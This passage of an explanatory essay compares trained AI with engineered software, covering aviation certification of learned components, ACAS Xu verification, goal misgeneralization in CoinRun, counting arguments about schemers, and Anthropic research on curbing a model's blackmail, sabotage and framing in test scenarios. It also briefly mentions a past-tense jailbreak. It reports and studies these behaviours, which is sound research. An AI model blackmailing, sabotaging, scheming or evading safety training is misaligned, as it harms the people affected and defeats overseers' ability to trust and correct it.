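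A written specification also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the code against it. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts a large share of web traffic. One of its features let a computer send a server a short message, along with its length, and ask for the message back. The specification required servers to ignore any request that overstated the length. The programmer left out that check, so an attacker could send one word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, was in released versions for two years before researchers found it in 2014.

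Once programmers had found it, however, they could point to the faulty lines and the rule those lines broke. They added the missing check and could be confident that ordinary requests would still work. By contrast, when people got round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, no particular weight was known to be at fault. Developers can add past-tense requests to the training data, but they have to test the model again to find out what else has changed.

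Knowledge of conventional software is also easier to recover. A programmer who inherits old code may not know why a line is there, but somebody once had a reason for it, and the names, comments and records of changes often reveal it. Researchers who study a network's weights may discover that a weight does something useful, as Gao and colleagues did, but nobody put it there for that purpose.

### Whether the difference is one of degree

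On each of the four questions, trained and designed systems differ only in degree, and none of the features in question is unique to language models. An antenna can have parts without functions, a hand-written legal-advice program would lack a full specification, and a change to one server can ruin a trading firm.

The combination of these difficulties in a language model is more distinctive. NASA's engineers could do without assigned functions because they had a theory of antennas and a precise specification. The makers of a digit reader have no specification, but it has a narrow job and only ten possible answers, so they can learn most of what they need to know from a large set of examples. Linux programmers can trace a surprising effect back through the code. Developers of a language model cannot rely on any of these to the same extent, and the model has a far wider range of uses than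 an antenna or a digit reader.

Attempts to add design have so far done little to change this. Tracr's compiler gave every weight a function but could not produce a language model. Sparse training let researchers make a correct prediction from the parts of a small model, but it took an enormous amount of computing power. Labels were feasible in a model of 8 billion weights, but Basu and colleagues could not use them to get the effects they wanted.

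A deployed assistant is somewhat easier to predict than the model inside it, because part of it is ordinary software. If that software gives the model no way to send anything to a payment system, the developers can be sure that the assistant won't buy anything by itself, much as Deep Blue's builders could be sure that it would move its bishops only diagonally. The developers need to understand how the assistant is connected to other systems, but not the model's weights. The guarantee gets weaker as they connect the assistant to more systems, since an assistant that can browse the web and run its own programs may be able to buy things in ways that nobody thought to block.

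## What happens when a trained component goes into an aircraft

Aircraft makers want to use trained components for jobs that nobody can program well by hand, such as spotting other aircraft in camera images. They must show regulators that any new system does its job and that its failures are rare or mild enough to accept. Regulators have therefore had to work out which of the usual evidence manufacturers can't produce for a trained component, and what could replace it.

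### The missing requirements

Engineers can trace requirements from the whole aircraft down to each bolt in a wing and back. They do the same for the aircraft's electronics, where the lowest level is the *item*, a single piece of hardware or software.

Suppose engineers wrote a program by hand to warn pilots about other aircraft in a camera's view. An aircraft on a collision course stays in roughly the same place in the picture and grows, so one requirement might be to flag any object that does this. The engineers could explain how this requirement helps prevent collisions and point to the lines of code that meet it. A trained detector may or may not use the same cue. Its developers have an overall requirement to detect aircraft and a large set of weights, but no intermediate requirements that connect the two.

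The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that with a learned component, "those links are broken". The designer cannot derive requirements that describe how the network works, so there is nothing to compare with the level above. The network itself takes the place of the lowest-level requirements.

A trained network is a mathematical function, and the FAA calls the work of putting that function into code and chips "entirely traditional". Engineers can still trace the steps from the network to the hardware. They can check that the aircraft's computer calculates exactly what the weights specify, but they can't explain why the weights specify that calculation rather than another.

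They also lose a standard check on their own tests. Programmers of flight software measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. If some lines never run, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage, and the figure reveals nothing. (The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.)

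Failure analysis is even harder. Cosgrove's one-in-a-billion calculation for airliners depends on a list of the parts and the ways each can fail. The FAA warns that a learned component's abnormal behaviour may not be "identified, or even identifiable". It suggests stress-testing the component heavily, then doing more tests on the system and the aircraft, but tests reveal failures one at a time and don't produce a complete list.

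The FAA and NASA have been exploring a more general scheme that requires three properties. *Intent* means that the stated behaviour is what people want, and *correctness* means that the product behaves as stated. *Innocuity* means that any part of the product not needed for the stated behaviour does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A programmer can search ordinary code for functions that no requirement calls for, as Knight Capital should have done with its old trading function, but nobody can tell which of a network's weights the requirements need.

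### A frozen algorithm with a responsible designer

The FAA divides trained components into two classes. *Learned AI* stops changing before it goes into service. If the manufacturer retrains it on new data, the new version needs its own approval. *Learning AI* keeps adapting in flight, so regulators could not examine every version and would have to approve the learning process instead.

For now the FAA is concentrating on learned AI. In 2024 it thought that an agreed method for the most critical learned components might be possible in three to five years, and that learning AI would remain a research topic for more than three years. Aviation has therefore postponed the problem that worries Byrnes, which is future systems that learn on the job.

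The FAA also insists on treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". An AI system can do the work of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot, because it can't be accountable. Responsibility stays with the people who design and maintain it. The rule also has a practical purpose for pilots, because a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to make human mistakes, and its actual malfunctions may be very different.

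Naming a responsible designer settles who has to produce the evidence, but it doesn't make the network easier to predict. A designer who can't explain the network still has to convince the regulator some other way.

### Europe's substitute

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to trained components *learning assurance*. The formal definition requires planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also meet its requirements and cope with new and disturbed inputs. EASA developed the idea in a joint project with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on autonomous flight.

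Engineers often draw the ordinary process as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the design of each item, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the items, the systems and the aircraft. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. For a camera that detects traffic, the work would go roughly like this:

1. State the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the detector has to work. These might include daylight, certain altitudes, and aircraft within a certain distance.
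2. Set requirements for the data. The pictures must cover that domain, with accurate labels, and the developers must keep separate sets for training, tuning and the final test.
3. Train the network, keeping a record of the data and settings behind each version.
4. Test it on the independent pictures, with added noise and in unusual conditions, and put a number on how much worse it may do on new ones.
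5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. Test it as part of the larger system and then the aircraft, as with any other component.
7. Monitor it in service for falling performance, and for changes in the inputs it receives.

This process lets engineers trace a model's history. If the detector misses an aircraft, they can find out which pictures were used to train that version, but not which requirement a particular weight serves.

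The first step, declaring a domain, turns some questions about unfamiliar conditions into questions about familiar ones. In the earlier toy case, a model trained on ascending lists might have learned to give either the largest digit or the last one. If the product will only ever receive ascending lists, the developer doesn't need to know which. This works only if somebody can keep the product inside the domain, or at least notice when it leaves. That is easy if the limit is an altitude, but harder if the limit is "clear weather" or if a new type of drone appears that is in none of the pictures.

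Performance on new inputs is also hard to quantify. EASA managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways for manufacturers to meet its learning-assurance objectives, as described in its *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report. For the cases that worry regulators most, the difficulty is the number of test hours required. Aviation classifies systems by the worst effect of a failure, and this classification determines how strict the development process must be, with level A the strictest. The table uses the failure frequencies in European guidance for large aircraft. Its last column gives the number of failure-free hours testers would need to be 95 percent confident of meeting each one.

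| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable frequency per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

For ordinary software, regulators accept evidence of careful development instead of requiring tests that demonstrate these frequencies. Butler and Finelli showed that such testing is infeasible at the top of the table. Training breaks the links that make up much of the development evidence. Testing can plausibly make up for the loss at level D, and perhaps at level C with large collections of recorded and simulated flights. It can't at levels A and B, where EASA has said it will not accept trained components at first.

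The two regulators disagree about what the evidence should cover. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that a planned international standard emphasises the development process over the resulting component. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable features of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and show that the model meets them. This resembles SRI's distinction between how hard developers tried and how well they did. The FAA's demand seems reasonable, since two networks from the same careful process can differ, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they varied the random seed. But measurements of the finished model have the limits in the table above.

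### Rules in draft, and the first applicants

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI (NPA 2025-07) on November 10, 2025. It wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act, and they set general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Aviacionaldia, an aviation news site, lists supervised and unsupervised learning among the methods the proposal covers. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet issued its responses as of September 10.

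A second proposal is supposed to fit this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned it for 2026, and Ryan still described it as forthcoming. In June 2026 EASA published new draft guidance that extends its work to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The guidance indicates what EASA will expect of applicants, but it is not a rule.

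The planned international standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on standards of this kind since 2019. A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments on the draft, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now gives a target of December 31, 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

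The first edition of the standard will apply only to networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop changing, and only to functions up to level C. If the safety analysis puts a function at level A or B, the manufacturer can't use the standard for that function.

Individual projects have meanwhile gone ahead under the existing rules. Collins Aerospace uses a small neural network to replace a computationally heavy calculation in a function that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial, at level D. The FAA approved a document setting out what evidence would show that the network complies, but that did not amount to approving a product.

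Daedalean has tried something harder, a camera system that detects other aircraft, and applied to both regulators for approval at level C. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported in June that the system had gone through two of four audits and that certification was likely by the end of the year. The system appears not to have been certified by January 2026, when Destinus (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs.

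*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US government's transport research repository, covers work done between 2021 and 2024. It concludes that methods of assurance and certification need significant advances before AI can go into safety-critical systems.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Engineers have studied ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, far more thoroughly than these other trained components. It belongs to a family called ACAS X. Designers of the older system on airliners wrote its logic around particular scenarios. For ACAS X, engineers instead wrote a statistical model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked out which advice had the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a table.

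An early version of the ACAS Xu table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for the kind of computer that regulators approve for aircraft. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it. Their inputs are

- the distance to the other aircraft,
- its direction,
- its heading,
- the speeds of the two aircraft.

Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of 45 networks the system uses.

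Each network has six middle layers of 50 units and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. The 45 networks together contain about 600,000 of these numbers and fit into three megabytes, which makes them several hundred times smaller than the table.

Testing them on many situations would leave gaps between the tests. *Formal verification* aims to close the gaps by proving that a network meets a requirement for every input in some range. A toy network with one input, x, and two units shows how this can work:

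y = max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 4 − x)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 10, and y must never fall below 1. Each unit is either "on", passing its sum along, or "off", outputting zero, so there are four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 2 | 4 − x, which is at least 2 |
| On | On | 2 to 4 | Always 2 |
| On | Off | 4 to 10 | x − 2, which is at least 2 |
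| Off | Off | None | Impossible |

The requirement therefore holds for every x in the range, including values nobody has tried. Within each case the network is a straight-line formula, which is easy to analyse. The difficulty is that 300 units give 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that can rule out huge numbers of cases at once. They also proved that verifying a network's behavior is NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every network very probably doesn't exist. The program still settled most of their questions about the ACAS Xu networks. For example, they proved that all 42 networks they checked meet the requirement not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

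Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst of the five scores when the other aircraft is more than ten miles away and much slower. The program found exceptions in 35 of 36 networks. In those situations, the system would tell the drone to turn. An engineer could find these exceptions without flying anything, and the program gave the exact distance, angles and speeds that caused each one.

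The successful proofs cover less than they seem to. The one about an aircraft straight ahead applies at distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would change the drone's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. It helps to know that the network won't call this situation clear, but it would help a pilot more to know that the network gives useful advice half a minute earlier.

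None of the requirements was that the two aircraft avoid colliding. Whether they do depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in between. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the networks' advice prevents collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found situations in which following the advice led to a collision.

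This is a mixed result for engineering-style prediction. The proofs about single pieces of advice were correct, but the system as a whole was still unsafe. The analysis did find the collisions before the networks went into service, though, and it did so by working from the weights and the laws of motion, as engineers are supposed to.

Engineers can also put a network inside a system they trust more. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed combining the networks with a safety net that uses part of the original table. The FAA is interested in arrangements like this, in which a monitor switches control to a backup, but it asks why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time. For ACAS Xu, the reason is that the full table takes up too much memory. The question is harder to answer for a camera that detects traffic,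 because a backup that reliably recognised aircraft would make the network unnecessary.

### How large a network can be

Verification programs have improved a great deal since 2017. One of the original ACAS Xu proofs took about two days, and later programs settle nearly all of the same questions within two minutes each. Researchers now compare their programs in an annual competition, which in 2022 included questions about an image classifier with about 138 million weights, 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 2,700 times as many weights as that classifier.

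Besides the difference in size, the questions differ in scope. The ACAS Xu questions concern whole regions of possible encounters. Each question about the image classifier concerns one particular picture, and whether small changes to some of its pixels could change the label. A proof for one picture doesn't cover the next. Programs can handle large networks partly because the questions about them are so narrow.

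Researchers also can't prove a claim about a network unless they can state it precisely enough for a program to check. A program can directly use the condition "the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away", because it is a range of numbers. It can't use "the picture contains an aircraft", because nobody can define an aircraft, or a handwritten 7, in terms of pixels. For a language model, researchers could in principle prove that swapping certain words in one prompt never changes the answer from "no" to "yes". But however fast their computers were, they could not prove that the model never helps anyone make a weapon until someone defined such help precisely enough for a program to check.

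### Conditions that a general-purpose model lacks

Trained components are easiest to check with ordinary engineering methods when they imitate something engineers already had, which is also when training is least necessary. Collins's network replaces a slow calculation, and the ACAS Xu networks replace a bulky table. In both cases the original serves as a specification, so engineers can compare the network with it on any input they choose.

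| Condition | ACAS Xu networks | Camera traffic detector | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay fixed in service | Yes | Yes | Usually, until the next version |
| Bounded conditions of use | Yes, as ranges of numbers | Yes, though some limits are hard to check | No |
| Checkable specification | Yes, the original table | Partly, through labelled pictures | Only for a few rules |
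| Small enough for proofs about whole regions | Yes | Unlikely | No |

A general-purpose model can meet the first condition. Most models in use today would count as learned AI in the FAA's terms, because their weights don't change during a conversation. But developers replace them every few months, and in aviation each replacement would need its own approval. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations can also behave differently from the one its developers tested, even with the same weights.

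The lack of bounded conditions is more serious. Almost every step of learning assurance depends on the operational design domain, which determines which data are representative, which tests are relevant and which changes to watch for in service. A developer who offers a general-purpose model for legal advice, love poems and software has no such domain on which to base a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

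Some of what is missing depends on how the model is used rather than on the model itself. Suppose an airline used a language model only to turn a pilot's spoken request into one of five radio settings, and the pilot had to confirm each one. The airline could describe the conditions of use, collect thousands of recorded requests with the right answers, and use ordinary software to reject any other output. A wrong setting would be a nuisance, so the function might belong at level D, where a few thousand hours of testing would provide some useful evidence. Nobody would have to understand the weights. But the airline would have learned very little about how the model behaves in other uses.

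Aviation's experience so far supports the claim that training removes a step engineers rely on, since the FAA, EASA and the manufacturers all identify the same missing step. It doesn't support Worden's stronger claim that nothing can replace that step. Regulators are willing to accept substitutes where a failure would do limited harm, and they may accept more as trained components build up the kind of service record that Downer thinks aviation safety really depends on. They have not yet agreed on any substitute where a failure could bring down an airliner.

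## Whether training determines what a model aims at

The ACAS Xu networks only had to reproduce a table, so engineers could check them one piece of advice at a time. An AI agent built on a language model may work on a task for hours and choose its own steps. Knowing what it is trying to achieve would help a great deal in predicting what it will do in a situation nobody has tested. Developers choose what to reward during training, but the model may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward.

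Here, a model's *aim* is the outcome that best explains its choices, including its choices in new conditions. A model can have an aim without having feelings or being able to describe the aim.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental examples of an agent learning an aim that nobody gave it. One agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't just memorise a route. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of play.

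In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to new conditions but its aim is wrong. Falling into the first pit would instead have been a failure of ability.

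The points could not distinguish the two aims during training:

| Aim | Points with the coin at the end | Points with the coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go as far right as possible | 10 | 0, unless the agent hits the coin by accident |

As with the ascending lists, more training on the same levels would not have helped. The reward was correct, since the developers wanted the agent to get the coin and gave it points for doing so. The training procedure's inductive biases must have determined what the agent aimed at, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn than "get the coin".

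A third aim, "go to the wall", would also explain what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. But the agent also had a *critic*, a part that estimates how much reward is coming and so guides what the rest of the agent learns. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there had no discernible effect on them. Two parts of one agent, trained together on the same reward, had learned two different wrong aims. Anyone who inferred the agent's aim from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

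The same paper proposes a way to tell whether a failing agent has an aim. The method compares how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular place with how likely the path would be if it were following a fixed rule with no destination. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of having a destination to an agent that kept going to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 to an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation soon becomes impractical in environments much bigger than a grid.

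### How much variety is enough

The problem is easy to fix once somebody knows about the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun*, an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in levels with moved coins, without any reward information there.

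The failure was also consistent across random seeds, so one failed agent was a good guide to the rest.

It is harder to predict how much variety a task needs. In another of the 2021 experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though this sometimes led it to the wrong place.

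Another agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the display in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. A person might have predicted that it would hoard keys, but probably not that it would try to collect the ones in the display.

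### Squirrels and dogs

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more capable AIs to go wrong in a similar way, and compare training to natural selection. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but produced people who use contraception. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online supplement to their book, gives simpler examples. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct, not as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if experimenters have silenced it.

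The beaver is much like the CoinRun agent. For its ancestors, leaks and the sound of water went together, so a beaver that responded to the sound did as well as one that understood leaks. Such an instinct was also far easier to evolve than an understanding of dams. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise picks up whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They add that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit a chatbot's training data equally well. In their view, developers play the role of natural selection rather than that of engineers.

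Training and natural selection both select mechanisms by their results, and both can produce one that works only in familiar surroundings. But nobody directed natural selection, so some critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding, where breeders decide which traits to reward and where to raise the animals. This method worked fairly well with dogs. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

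Developers choose a model's training text and rewards in much the same way, and they can change both if they dislike the result. They have more power than a breeder, who has to wait for a useful variation to turn up, because gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight. But a breeder can watch dogs in the same sorts of homes and fields where their puppies will live, whereas AI developers want to know what a model will do in situations it has never encountered. Langosco and colleagues had complete control over their agent's levels and rewards, but they prevented the wrong aim only when they used that control to move the coin.

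Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is quite unlike natural selection in some ways. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that everything evolution learned had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up about 1,000 times as much space. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this bad news because, they argue, genes that make a creature genuinely friendly are a compact way to make it look friendly, while a model has enough room to learn to look friendly without being friendly.

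Their critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. No genome contains the concept of passing on one's genes, so evolution could not make people aim at it directly. A language model has room for complicated concepts, including what its developers want, and can explain them on request. Both sides have found a real consequence of the extra room, but neither has shown whether a model's behaviour in a new situation will depend on the concept it can explain or on something that usually accompanied it.

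### Counting possible minds

Another argument for pessimism does not involve animals. A *counting argument*, as *counting arguments in ai safety* describes it, starts with a space that contains many more Xs than Ys and concludes that we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Here, the Xs are AIs with aims that would be bad for us.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks that Yudkowsky's case has always depended on this reasoning. He compares it with the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Evolution doesn't draw proteins at random, and developers don't draw minds at random either. They train models on text that people wrote, and each model is rather similar to the ones before it.

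Belrose and Pope develop the objection in detail in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They dispute the claim that training will probably produce *schemers*, models that behave well for now so that they can pursue other aims later. The argument for this claim is that there are "more" schemers, because a schemer could have almost any ultimate aim and still score well in training, whereas a model without ulterior motives needs a fairly specific aim.

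Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

About 10^430,096,561 possible networks fit the 992 correct sums used in training, and nearly all of them are hopeless at new sums. Yet networks trained on those sums do learn to add numbers they haven't seen, so counting the possible networks is a poor guide to what training produces. Researchers have made some of the bad networks on purpose by rewarding a network for failing on new examples. Bad networks often lie close to good ones, but ordinary training misses them.

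This is a good reason not to assume that unwanted aims are likely just because there are many of them, but a much weaker reason to expect the intended aim. The CoinRun agent did well on new levels, so its training had also avoided the patternless rules, but it still learned "go right". Researchers also spent decades finding methods that work on new examples, and used held-out data to check whether they had succeeded. They have had much less practice at getting models to learn the intended aim.

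Gyges is only partly right about Yudkowsky and Soares, because the squirrel argument is about what is easiest to learn, not what is most common. But he does quote a statement from their side that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it, and the squirrel argument doesn't support a claim that strong.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has any aim beyond the patterns in its behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no exact fact of the matter, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that could feed themselves where they lived. Developers likewise only need a model that behaves well wherever it is likely to be used.

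That is a reasonable account of what "aim" means, and Langosco and colleagues also define it by behaviour. But the two descriptions of the frog lead to different predictions about what it will do if someone throws it a black pellet. Belrose and Pope acknowledge this kind of gap when they list as an open question which of a model's learned patterns will control its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

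### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has tried to set a model's aims on purpose. After Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a scenario set at a fictional company, Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause and for training that would prevent it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame a gap in the safety training, which had consisted very largely of ordinary chats. They think that when the model had to act by itself with software tools, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

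Researchers gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training. They then ran three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and measured how often it did so.

| Further training | Tokens of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
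| More examples of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The small gain in the second row is surprising, because every example showed the model doing the right thing in nearly the same situation as the test. The last row matters more for prediction. In those examples the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they look much less like the tests, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about the model's own temptations.

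The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an automated audit that was broader than the three tests. Training on near-copies of the tests suppressed the behaviour those tests measured, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than its successor Opus 4.5, so its blackmail score alone would have been a misleading forecast of its behaviour there.

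Anthropic's *constitution* for Claude, a document about how the model should act and why, is the nearest thing these developers have to a specification. A list of rules covers only the cases its writers thought of, so Anthropic includes the reasons in the hope that the model will work out what to do in other cases. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. With a large mixture of the two, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the constitution doesn't mention such a scenario and the stories weren't written around it. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

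Part of this process resembles traceability. To create the advice examples, the team divided the constitution into sections and wrote dilemmas for each one, so they can link each example to a section, but not to any of the model's weights.

Some things did not carry over. The models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, and so did Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They also can't fully explain why the methods work. They had Claude rewrite each reply in the advice examples to fit the constitution better. When they skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of 1 percent, hardly better than with no further training. They learned how much the step mattered by testing with and without it, much as engineers at Stanford once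 found good propellers by testing them.

Later evidence from Anthropic's own programmes is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents invented training methods and tried them on a small scale. Their best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what they were looking for.

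Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, he judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training can also spread an unwanted trait much more widely than intended, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. By then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it had deployed since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey lists cyberattacks on real systems among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AIs.

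These findings are compatible. Developers have given models aims that extend well beyond the training examples, but they can't yet predict which training will do this or how far the aims will extend.

### An objective with a known best answer

In all of this work, developers train a model and then find out what it aims at. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes choosing an objective whose best possible result developers can describe before training. The seven-car model was predictable in this way because its loss had a single lowest point that anyone could calculate.

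Their model would estimate how likely statements are to be true. The ideal result is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from given starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. This is a definite target, although nobody can calculate it exactly for a large model.

The proposal includes two precautions against unplanned aims. Before training, a program would relabel most of the text as claims by particular people, so that "I don't want to die" becomes "this author wrote that she doesn't want to die". The model would then learn to explain people's desires instead of imitating how they express them. During training, nothing would reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so the predictor would be "disinterested", with no stake in what happens. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes, and even choosing between saved copies of the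 model by how well their predictions turned out in use.

Once in service, the predictor would also estimate the harm that an answer might do, and the system would withhold the answer if the estimate was too high. A predictor counts as dangerous if the system would still be too likely to cause serious harm with this check in place. The main result limits the chance of getting one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

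R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when their weights are random. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most R times C. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the upper bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

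Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot would need many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot needed the predictor to underestimate harm on 30 occasions. If a random predictor had a one in ten chance of making each error, independently of the others, its chance of making all 30 would be 10^−30. Such calculations can be badly wrong when failures share a cause, as happened with the backup parts of aircraft, and a hidden planning process inside the network could cause all 30 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues consider that possibility and argue that such predictors would also be rare.

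This is also a counting argument, but one for safety. It avoids the mistake that Belrose and Pope criticise, because C allows for the fact that training does not pick networks at random. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on C being small. The paper argues that it should be, since nothing in the training points towards harm, but doesn't measure C for any real training process. CoinRun is a reason for caution, because training produced "go right" across many seeds even though nothing in the reward favoured it over "go to the coin".

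The argument also assumes that

- nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the result;
- the data contain enough information for even a perfect reasoner to recognise the dangers;
- the relabelling works, although the paper gives only requirements for it and no finished program.

The proposal does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build around a predictor. The last exclusion is important because many people want AI to do things for them as well as answer questions. The proposal still offers a reason, settled before training, to expect one kind of failure to be rare, which no current chatbot has. Whether that reason is a good one depends on a number that nobody has measured.

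### What result would settle the dispute

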